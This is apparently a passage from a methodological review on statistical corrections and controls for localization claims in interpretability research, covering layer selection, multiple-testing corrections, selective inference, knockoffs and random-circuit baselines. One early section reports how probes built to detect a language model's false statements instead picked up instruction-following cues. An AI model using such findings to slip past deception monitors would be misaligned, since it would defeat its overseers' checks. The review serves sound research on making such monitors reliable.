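For the indirect object task, the private set also contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training data nor the public test data, so a circuit that depends on particular names will score worse on it. The organizers fix the corrupted counterpart of every prompt, so a researcher cannot raise a score by choosing a more favorable comparison. The indirect object task has 40,000 prompts, but a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects has only 260 to divide among the four sets, so neither selection nor testing can be very precise for that task.

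### When validation picks the wrong layer

Researchers who train probes or steer models now often choose the layer using held-out data, which may be split off from the probe's training set or cover entirely different concepts. The more similar the validation data are to the training data, the more easily a layer can score best because of something that only those two sets share.

This happened in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt existing probes meant to detect when a model makes false statements. They chose each probe's layer using held-out examples from its own training set, and took the earliest layer when several tied for the best score. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, this gave layers between 18 and 34 for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two of them.

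The training data probably explain why early layers were chosen. One of the two probes was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the wording of the instruction revealed the label. The other was trained on the answers "Yes" and "No" to the single question "Are you being deceptive?" Even an early layer can distinguish one word from another. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same cues, so adding more of them would not have changed the choice.

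Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made an exception for these two probes. Following the original developers' procedure, they chose later layers, 22 and 36, by their scores on a different data set of deceptive role-play. They say this gave the probes an advantage, and they also published the results for the early layers. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and values near 0 mean the probe consistently ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

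| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Layer 22 | Yes/no probe, layer 5 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant against a persona with false beliefs | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers placed under the persona's instructions | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer is the more likely continuation | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| False answer matches a character's private belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
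| False answer follows a formatting instruction, true one breaks it | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

The early layers were close to chance on most tests. The later layers carried much stronger signals, but these often weren't about truth. At layer 22, the instruction probe did well on the first test but scored only 0.170 on the last, which suggests it had learned to recognize obedience to instructions. The yes/no probe at layer 36 was almost perfect on the last test and exactly backward on the one about private beliefs. Neither the validated layer nor its replacement supports the claim that the model represents truthfulness there.

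The first two rows also show how a test set can share a flaw with the training data. In the first test, every false answer came with a persona's instructions and every true answer came with the ordinary assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instructions. When both answers were placed under the persona's instructions to remove that cue, the score of another probe, which reads the model's activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

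Choosing the layer on data that lack the training set's shortcuts would help, provided that the final test uses a third source. A researcher with several differently built data sets can hold out each in turn for the final test, train the probe on some of the others, and choose the layer on the remaining ones. This works like leave-one-template-out, but with whole data sets instead of templates. It favors layers where the probe still works when the source changes.

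## Correcting for a search over many layers and components

Researchers may have to use the same prompts for the search and the test, either because the data set is too small to split or because they want to test every head in a model. Several statistical corrections make this valid by requiring a higher score at a location found by searching than at one chosen in advance. These corrections limit false positives, but most of them do not correct the inflated effect size.

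### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

Suppose a researcher tests *m* heads and computes a p-value for each, which is the chance of a score at least as high as the observed one if the head had no effect. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm among the *m* tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the heads that the researcher declares significant, where the share counts as zero if the researcher declares no heads significant.

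The Bonferroni rule keeps the family-wise error rate at or below a chosen level α. When *m* heads are tested, it accepts a head only if its p-value is at most α/*m*. Multiplying each p-value by *m* and comparing it with α gives the same result. Each head without an effect has at most an α/*m* chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of them passes is at most the sum of these chances, which is no more than α. This holds even if the tests are correlated. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a search for heads that detect whether a token has appeared before, applied the rule to the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, with a threshold of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

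The Benjamini-Hochberg rule keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen level *q*:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*.
3. Accept the *k* heads with the smallest p-values.

Take ten heads, of which four have p-values above 0.2. The other six, invented for illustration, are below.

| Rank *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
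|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Limit, 0.05 × *k*/10 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

Without correction, all six heads are significant at the 5 percent level. Bonferroni keeps two of them, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third head, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because a head with a larger p-value meets its limit. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent and under many forms of positive correlation.

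A claim that names one head needs family-wise control. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a list of candidates for further study, where a few mistakes do little harm. It gives little assurance about any single entry, because whether a head passes depends on the others in the list. The fifth head above passed with a p-value of 0.024, but if that had been the lowest of the ten p-values, its threshold would have been 0.005.

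Either rule corrects only for the tests that the researcher counts. Someone who tries three metrics on 144 heads and reports the best combination has run 432 tests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests claims about the roles of attention heads. It applies Benjamini-Hochberg within each family of its newer tests and reports that its correction for the older ones is incomplete.

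### The max-statistic permutation test

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when scores are correlated, as they are at neighboring layers. A max-statistic permutation test accounts for this correlation without requiring the researcher to estimate it. For a search over probes, the test works as follows.

1. Run the whole search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, using the same shuffle at every layer.
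3. Run the whole search again, including the training of the probes and any choice of settings, and record only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The 95th percentile of the shuffled best scores can also be applied as a threshold to every layer, with a family-wise error rate of 5 percent. If 32 layers have independent noise, the threshold is about 2.95 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's. If the noise at every two layers has a correlation of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 2.2. A best layer at 2.5 standard errors then has a p-value of about 0.03, whereas Bonferroni would give 0.20.

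The scores must be on a common scale. If raw effects are twice as noisy at layer 30 as elsewhere, most of the shuffled maxima will come from layer 30, and the resulting threshold will be too high for real effects at less noisy layers to reach. Dividing each effect by its standard error avoids this.

The shuffled searches must also repeat every choice that the real search made. *The Anxiety of Influence* includes a test that does not do this. It reports the four heads most selective for repeated tokens and compares their average selectivity with the averages of 10,000 random groups of four heads. No random group matched it, so the paper reports *p* < 0.0001. But no group can have a higher average than the top four heads, and a random group will almost never be those same four, because there are about 17 million possible groups. The p-value would have been just as small if all 144 scores had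 been noise. The gap between the heads is better evidence, since the four had selectivities above 30 and none of the other 140 exceeded 1.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows the more careful approach. Ablation had singled out four heads in the language model Gemma 4 31B, and all four were among the 38 of 192 heads with the highest scores for copying text. Shuffling the copying scores gave a p-value of 0.0013 for this overlap. The researchers had fixed the cut-off at 38 in advance, but to test how much the result depended on such choices, they repeated the analysis using whichever of three scores and three cut-offs gave the best result in each shuffle. The p-value rose to 0.0133, which is still significant.

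### Sign flips and whole clusters

A patching experiment may have no labels to shuffle, but it does have a difference for each prompt at each layer, such as the effect of patching the layer minus the effect of a control patch. If patching has no effect at any layer and the differences are spread symmetrically around zero, each difference was as likely to be negative as positive. The researcher therefore gives each prompt a random sign, multiplies its differences at all layers by that sign, computes a t-statistic for every layer and keeps the largest. Using one sign for all layers preserves the correlation between layers.

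Prompts that share a template need to have their signs flipped together. In the earlier example of 500 prompts from 20 templates with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect was 3.4, so the true standard error is √3.4, or 1.84, times what one would calculate from 500 independent prompts. Flipping the prompts one by one underestimates this noise. In a search over 32 layers with independent noise, the test will then produce a false alarm in about 84 percent of studies with no effect, instead of 5 percent, even though it corrects for the number of layers.

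The same applies to shuffled labels. If every prompt in a template has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels among templates. If each template contains matched prompts with both labels, the researcher should swap all of a template's labels or none of them.

With *c* clusters there are 2^*c* patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2^*c*. Four templates cannot give a significant result at the 5 percent level, because 1/16 is 0.0625. Five templates can reach 0.031, but only if the effect has the same sign in all five.

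### A search over 1,089 locations

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, combined these tests with held-out data in a single large search. The study examined how Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, represents 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49. The groups fall into six types, each combining two attributes. For every pair of groups of the same type, Robbani computed how differently the two groups answered Pew Research Center survey questions, and how far apart the model's activations were at each location when prompted with a description of each group. A location's score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high score means that groups with similar opinions tend to have similar activations there.

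The search covered 33 points in the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward outputs. For each type of group, an attention head scored highest. Robbani then corrected for the search in three ways.

- The permutation test shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and recomputed the scores of all 1,024 heads each time. It left out the other 65 locations, which would have added little to so large a search.
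- The held-out-template method chose the head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth, with each wording held out in turn.
- The split-half method chose the head using half the groups and scored it on the other half. Robbani repeated this with 200 random splits and took the median.

The 18 groups defined by age and party form 153 pairs, but pairs that share a group are not independent. This is why it matters here to shuffle groups instead of pairs, and templates matter for the same reason.

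| Type of group | Best head, as selected | Held-out template | Split halves | Max-statistic p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | < 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.0155 |

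All six results are significant after correction, but the selected scores are all too high, by 0.05 to 0.24. For race and religion, the split-half score is less than half the selected score. On shuffled data, the best of the 1,024 heads had an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type, so this search routinely produces by chance a correlation that would look impressive if only one head had been tested.

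Neither held-out column is a perfect estimate. The held-out-template method selects and scores the head using the same groups and survey answers, so it can't remove noise that comes from them. The split-half method does remove that noise, but it chooses the head using half as many groups, so it may pick a worse one.

A significant maximum is also weak evidence of which head is best. For religion and party, the split-half method chose head 16 in layer 11 in 87 of the 200 splits, but for race and religion, it chose no head more than 22 times. Some heads probably reflect how opinions differ by race and religion, but these data are not enough to identify the best one.

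Robbani also tested head 16 in layer 11 on all six types and reports that it passes a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads in each. But the test used 1,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, well above the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00005. Passing that threshold would take at least 20,000 shuffles. The max-statistic test is a better check. Its thresholds for the six types ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. The head passes on five types, where it scored at least 0.47, but fails on the sixth, race and religion, where it scored 0.33.

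Comparisons between kinds of component can be distorted when one kind has more candidates to search. The best head beat the best point in the residual stream by an average of 0.20, but the head was chosen from 1,024 candidates and the point from only 33. When Robbani put both through the same held-out-template procedure, the average lead fell to about 0.15. Heads kept a clear advantage in five of the six types.

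The study also tested whether the model uses this information when it answers. Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer with those from a prompt about a different group, and measured how far the model's predicted answers moved toward that group's real ones. Robbani repeated this at every layer, using 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair for each type. The max-statistic test found a significant best layer in four of the six types when it flipped the sign of each of the 240 items separately, but in none when it flipped whole pairs. For race and ideology, the p-value at the best layer rose from 0.0005 to 0.066.

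That best layer was layer 11, which Robbani had already selected using the distances between groups. The same result has a p-value of 0.0020 when treated as a test of one layer named in advance. This is also below 0.0042, the Bonferroni threshold for all 12 such tests in the study.

### Selective inference in its simplest case

Bonferroni and the max-statistic test compare the score of the highest-scoring layer or component with what a search of the same size would produce by chance. Selective inference instead compares it with the scores that layer or component could have had, given that it scored highest.

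Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers whose noise is independent. The best layer has a score of *z* = 3.0, meaning three standard errors above zero, and the runner-up has 2.6. If the best layer had been the only one tested, its one-sided p-value would be 1 − Φ(3.0) = 0.00135. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 32, giving about 0.043.

To win, however, the layer had to score above 2.6. Among layers with no effect, a share of 1 − Φ(2.6) = 0.0047 would score that high by chance, and 0.0013 would score above 3.0. The p-value conditional on having won is therefore

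(1 − Φ(3.0)) / (1 − Φ(2.6)) = 0.29

Both corrected p-values are valid, but they control different error rates. With Bonferroni, at most 5 percent of all such studies will report a false alarm. With the conditional test, when a layer without an effect wins, the study will report a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. The winning layer had to score above 2.6, so the conditional test uses only its margin of 0.4 as evidence.

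The conditional p-value therefore depends heavily on the runner-up. The table keeps the best score at 3.0, so Bonferroni gives 0.043 in every row.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional p-value |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.009 |
| 1.65 | 0.027 |
| 1.86 | 0.043 |
| 2.6 | 0.29 |
| 2.9 | 0.72 |

When no layer has an effect, the second-highest of 32 scores averages about 1.65. With a second-highest score near that value, the conditional test is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni. It loses power when the top two scores are close. If two layers both have large effects and score 8.0 and 7.9, the Bonferroni p-value is nearly zero and the conditional one is 0.45. Close scores are common in the residual stream, where an effect at one layer usually extends to its neighbors.

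Unlike the other corrections, selective inference can also adjust the estimated size of the effect. In the example with scores of 3.0 and 2.6, the true effect that makes the observed score most likely, given that the layer had the highest score, is 0.8 standard errors. But the 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, running from −6.3 to 4.7 standard errors, compared with 1.0 to 5.0 if the researcher ignores the search.

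### Conditioning on more complicated selections

Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) set out the general method in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*. They treat the data as normally distributed with a known covariance, and hold fixed the part that carries no information about the effect under test. The data can then vary only along a line, *a* + *bz*, where *z* is the test statistic. They then find every value of *z* for which the algorithm would have made the same selection. The p-value is the chance, among those values, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one.

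For the best of several layers this is easy to do by hand. If any two layers have noise with correlation ρ, raising the winner's score by one standard error raises the others by ρ. A layer with score *z*₁ and a runner-up at *z*₂ would still have won with any score above

(*z*₂ − ρ*z*₁) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0 this is 2.6, as before, and the p-value is 0.29. With ρ = 0.5 it is 2.2, and the p-value is about 0.10. With ρ = 0.9 it is −1.0, and the p-value is 0.0016. A lead of 0.4 is much stronger evidence when the two layers share most of their noise, so a researcher who assumes the wrong correlation can get a very different p-value.

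Other algorithms make many comparisons, and until recently a statistician had to work out by hand which data would lead to the same outcome. Katsuoka and colleagues wrote software, AutoSI, that records the condition behind each comparison as the algorithm runs. It works for any algorithm whose comparisons involve only sums, products and ratios of the data. They demonstrated it on methods that choose variables for a linear regression.

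### Selective inference on neural networks

Most applications to neural networks have involved images. A network that classifies brain scans can also produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced its decision. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) tests whether the highlighted region differs from the same region in a scan of a healthy person. In one scan without a tumor, an ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00 because the network had selected the region for looking unusual, while the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumor, both p-values were 0.00.

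Miwa and colleagues also compared the power of several valid methods in simulations. The Bonferroni correction had the least power because it had to account for all 2^256 possible regions in a 256-pixel image. A version of selective inference that conditions on more than the selection itself did better, but it missed effects that their own method found, because each additional condition narrows the range of data the result is compared with.

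Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to transformers that process images in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*. Earlier methods relied on networks whose output is piecewise linear, meaning that it changes in straight-line segments as the input changes. Attention is not piecewise linear, so they searched along the line numerically with a fine grid. In their example of a tumor-free scan, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective p-value was 0.801.

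The free software package si4onnx automates the calculation for piecewise-linear networks. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) explain in *si4onnx* that the usual alternatives work badly on single images, because a researcher can't split one image into a selection half and a test half, and if a few pixels are very bright, the network may highlight them even after the pixels have been shuffled. The package assumes that pixel noise is normally distributed, with a covariance that is known or estimated from separate data.

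*Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for variables chosen by their average contribution across many combinations of other variables. The test also accounts for using the same data to tune the model.

These methods test whether the pixels that a network picked out really differ from others, given noise in the image. None of them tests a localization claim, which is about a part of the network and is subject to noise from the choice of prompts. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) does test whether an attention head in a vision transformer responds to animals, but it specifies the head beforehand, so there is no search to correct for. No one appears to have published a selective-inference test for a search over heads or circuits.

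The method should be feasible when a researcher chooses the head with the largest average effect, because averages over many independent prompts are close to normal and the researcher can estimate their covariance from the prompts. Applying it to circuit discovery is harder. An algorithm that removes connections one at a time reruns the model after each removal, so working out what it would have selected from slightly different data requires knowing how the model would have behaved after sequences of removals the algorithm never tried. Researchers also have less need for the method because fresh prompts are usually easy to get. When data are scarce, as with the two unsafe responses available for one model in *PRISM*, the averages are far from normal and the method's assumptions fail.

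### Knockoffs for learned features

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, many of them correlated. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) searched such features with knockoffs, a method that controls the false discovery rate by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy.

The fake copies, or knockoffs, must have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do. The researcher generates them without looking at the labels, so they add no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. A single model then predicts the labels from real and fake features together. Each feature gets the score

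*W* = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method accepts features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest value for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

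Enkhbayar used a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 3, and 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. To have more sentences than features, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. This selection did not use the labels, so it did not bias the test. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method accepted 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

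The guarantee limits the *expected* share of false discoveries to 10 percent. The actual share among these 129 could be higher, although the paper says at one point that at most 10 percent of them are false. The guarantee requires knockoffs that reproduce the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but learned features are zero on most inputs. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5 percent of the sentences, a pattern that no normal distribution can reproduce. How much this weakens the guarantee is unknown.

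Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 percent of the features carry no signal about sentiment. The method can't show this, because a feature may also fail if its signal is too weak to detect, or if it duplicates another feature and so adds nothing to the prediction. Enkhbayar interprets features with strongly negative scores as misleading, but the method treats those scores as chance.

The paper's measures of how well the accepted features stand out are circular, because *W* decided which features were accepted and so a large difference in *W* was inevitable. The average *W* of the accepted features was 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rejected ones, and the two groups differed by 1.79 standard deviations. The same comparisons between the top quarter of random draws from a normal distribution and the rest give a ratio of 2.0 and a difference of 2.7 standard deviations.

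Finally, the method shows that features are associated with labels, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that it doesn't show that the model uses those features, and suggests combining it with interventions.

### When every component is significant

One objection to all these tests is that, with enough prompts, significance no longer shows which components matter. Almost every component of a trained network has at least a slight effect on almost every behavior. For 1,024 heads, the Bonferroni correction requires a score of 3.9 standard errors. With 40,000 independent prompts, a head will typically pass if its true effect is just 0.02 standard deviations.

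The objection is correct about tests against an effect of exactly zero. A researcher can instead test whether the effect exceeds the smallest one that would matter. In a sign-flip test, the researcher subtracts that smallest effect from every prompt's difference before flipping the signs. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.1 standard deviations, the head above clearly fails the test, and adding prompts strengthens that result.

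Whether a very small effect is significant can also depend on choices that the p-value does not account for. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) patched 42 components of a 27-billion-parameter model, replacing their outputs on each prompt with their outputs on a randomly paired prompt. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, four random pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 components were significant in all four. Another 12 were significant in only some pairings, and ten of these were single heads with effects of 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

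A patch may substantially shift the measured quantity but rarely change the model's answer. In another experiment, Mazaheri measured how strongly a model's activations favored the name of a language. Patching the attention output at layer 39 shifted this measure nearly as much as patching the whole residual stream there. But the attention patch changed the model's answer to the predicted one in only 1 of 80 cases, compared with 29 for the residual stream patch.

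With fewer prompts, the effects that pass a strict threshold look too large, a problem Yarkoni described in brain imaging. If a head's true effect is 2 standard errors, its estimate averages 2.6 when it passes a single test at the 5 percent level and 4.3 when it passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 heads.

A corrected p-value should not be presented as evidence that an uncorrected effect size is accurate. Robbani therefore treats the held-out correlations, not the selected ones, as the main results.

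If no data are left for a held-out estimate, the researcher can report a wider interval. For 32 layers, intervals that extend 3.16 standard errors on either side of each score, instead of the usual 1.96, have at least a 95 percent chance of covering all 32 true effects at once. They therefore cover the true effect of the highest-scoring layer at least as often. The layer that scored 3.0 would have an interval from −0.2 to 6.2 standard errors.

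## Choosing controls that a false localization would fail

Suppose a researcher picks eight attention heads for arithmetic using one set of prompts and finds, on another set, that ablating them lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points. This estimate has no selection bias, but if ablating almost any eight heads lowers accuracy as much, the result gives no reason to locate arithmetic in these eight. A held-out effect can also mislead when the method would have produced a location in any network, including one that never learned the task.

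Researchers check for these problems by repeating the measurement where the claimed mechanism should be absent. Each of these controls rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it rules out if the chosen location does clearly better | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random components, same number and layers | Any components at that depth would do | The chosen ones may matter for every task |
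| Low-ranked components | The ranking has nothing to do with the effect | Low-ranked components may have a role of their own |
| The location found for a different task | The components matter equally for both tasks | The tasks may differ in difficulty or answer format |
| Random directions | Any push of that size changes the behavior | The direction may encode something related to the concept |
| Shuffled labels | The search finds as much in noise | The two sets of prompts may differ in an unintended way |
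| Randomly initialized networks | The architecture and the input words are enough | The model may not use what the method found |

### Random components of the same number and layer

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found a clear difference between selected heads and random heads in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave a 410-million-parameter Pythia model strings of Bs and Cs, measured how its preference between "yes" and "no" changed with the number of each letter, and selected eight heads that carried much of this change. They then ablated those heads during a different task, in which the model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more reports supported one state than the other.

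| Heads ablated | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight selected on the reports task | 15.2 points |
| Eight selected on the letter strings | 8.2 points |
| Eight random heads, matched by layer | 0.8 points |

The heads found with letter strings clearly matter more for the reports than random heads do. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may help to weigh the reports or may only help to produce a yes-or-no answer. Ablating heads found for an unrelated yes-or-no task would help to distinguish these explanations.

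Random heads can also do as well as the selected ones. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) searched for heads that make a model misidentify an object when the picture contains a misleading written word. In a test on 3,166 multiple-choice questions, ablating the selected heads of a vision-language model raised accuracy by about 1 point. On the easy and medium versions of the test, ablating random heads from the same layers instead gave almost the same accuracy, within five correct answers. The selected heads did noticeably better only on the hard version, by 28 answers. The paper therefore doesn't claim that its selection beats random heads in this model. It also notes that it drew only one random set per version, so it cannot show how often a random set would do as well.

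The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected set is no different from the random ones, it has a 1 in *B* + 1 chance of beating all *B* of them, so a researcher needs at least 19 random sets to reach the 5 percent level. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared 46 identified heads with six random sets matched by layer, measuring how much ablating each set reduced one trained model's advantage over another. The identified heads caused the largest reduction on one mathematics benchmark but the third largest on two others. By chance alone, they would have a 14 percent chance of ranking first among the seven sets on a given benchmark, and a 37 percent chance of ranking first on at least one of three if the results were independent.

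Dahiya and Blondin drew 200 control sets by replacing each selected head with another from the same layer that had similar measurable properties. In the 160-million-parameter model, no control set came close to the selected heads on either measure, giving a p-value of 1/201, or 0.005. Another comparison gave the same p-value on the measure with two names, although the selected set had an effect of 0.319 and the best control set 0.316. The p-value depends only on rank, so researchers should also report the gap in effect size. On the measure with three names, at least one control set had a larger effect than the selected heads, 0.250 against 0.240.

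A random control is stricter when it matches the selected heads on more properties. Li and colleagues designed two further kinds of random set. One draws only from the 48 heads that had survived an earlier stage of their search, which excludes many heads that obviously do little. The other replaces each selected head with one from the same layer with a similar output size, in case a head matters only because it writes large values into the residual stream.

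An ablation may also harm the model so badly that almost every score falls. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed a core set of parameters, after which the model predicted human brain activity less well but also became extremely bad at predicting text. Comparison with a random ablation of the same size makes general damage a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out, because random parameters usually matter less to the model. The paper recommends controls that remove different parameters but cause the same overall loss of language ability. If removing the core parameters reduces brain prediction more than these controls do, general damage cannot explain the difference.

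An average can hide which prompts produce an effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, describes a learned feature that seemed important for the indirect object task as a whole but was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. Comparing the feature with its controls separately for each order would have shown this.

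### Low-ranked units and units for another task

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the localizer that had found language units would also find units for theory of mind and mathematics. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, they used three kinds of control on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

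For theory of mind, they used the same kind of localizer as AlKhamissi and colleagues, with ten stories per condition. The mathematics localizer compared 100 hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers between 1 and 20). They averaged each unit's activation over the words of a stimulus and ranked all units by the *t*-statistic for the contrast. They then set the top-ranked 1 percent of units to zero and measured the change in accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. For comparison, they did the same with the bottom-ranked 1 percent and with a random 1 percent, drawn 15 times per model.

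None of the benchmarks was used to choose the units. Three of them tested theory of mind, with 231, 686 and 642 questions. The mathematics localizer was tested on one text benchmark of 4,914 questions and two benchmarks with images, which were run only on the five vision-language models.

Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On the text benchmark for mathematics, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating the top units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the mathematics units lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

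A researcher who had only ablated the top theory-of-mind units and seen scores fall might have reported a theory-of-mind network. The controls show that this evidence would not have supported the claim, but they do not prove that the models lack specialized units.

The earlier calculation showed that ten stories per condition are too few to rank units reliably. But the mathematics localizer had 100 stimuli per condition and also failed, so a small sample cannot be the whole explanation. The contrast between hard and easy sums may be at fault. Hard sums contain longer numbers, so the localizer may have found units that respond to long numbers. Both conditions also require arithmetic, and subtracting one from the other removes whatever they have in common.

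The bottom units are also a poor neutral control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, but they ranked units by the signed *t*-statistic, so the lowest-ranked units are those that respond most strongly to the other condition, easy sums. It would not be surprising if removing them harmed mathematics. Units with a *t*-statistic near zero would be a better neutral control.

The comparisons with random units also have limits. Jamaa and colleagues drew these units from the whole model without matching them by layer. They tested significance across models, but five of the eleven language models belong to one family, and the image benchmarks included only five models. With so few models, the tests could miss a moderate difference.

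AlKhamissi's results for language showed that the localizer can be useful. Tsvilodub and colleagues also obtained clearer effects for some kinds of theory-of-mind experiment when they used larger sets of stimuli. Researchers therefore have to check the method separately for each behavior.

### Random circuits as a reference

For circuits, the equivalent of a random set of heads is a random subset of connections. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such comparisons into formal tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They began with three strict tests that an ideal circuit would pass.

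- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to lie between 40 and 60 percent.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its connections, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this shows how much an unnecessary connection matters, and each connection in the real circuit has to matter more.

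The tests covered six known circuits. Two came from synthetic networks, which researchers had built from a program so that they would know the true circuit, and four came from trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
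| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than: completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small contain many unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about 50 percent in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a problem, and a test with fewer prompts is less likely to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the errors, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

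Shi and colleagues therefore added two more flexible tests, which compare the circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit from complete paths between the model's input and output. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90 percent of random circuits, with 95 percent confidence, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100.

The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's connections. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large can easily miss a connection the behavior needs. If the behavior needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the circuit will include all 50 only 0.5 percent of the time. The result is consistent with these circuits containing connections the behavior depends on, but it does not show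 that every connection in them is needed.

The other flexible test compared the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing a random circuit of equal size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, patching the entire model with activations from a corrupted prompt did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

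Later work has used both easier and harder comparisons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Because every circuit got a perfect score, this control cannot distinguish good circuits from mediocre ones. Random connections need not form a path from input to output, so most such sets would probably do very little. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used a harder comparison, running each discovery method 30 times per task and comparing the resulting circuits with one another. This comparison revealed circuits that performed worse despite better faithfulness scores.

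### Why the control must repeat the search

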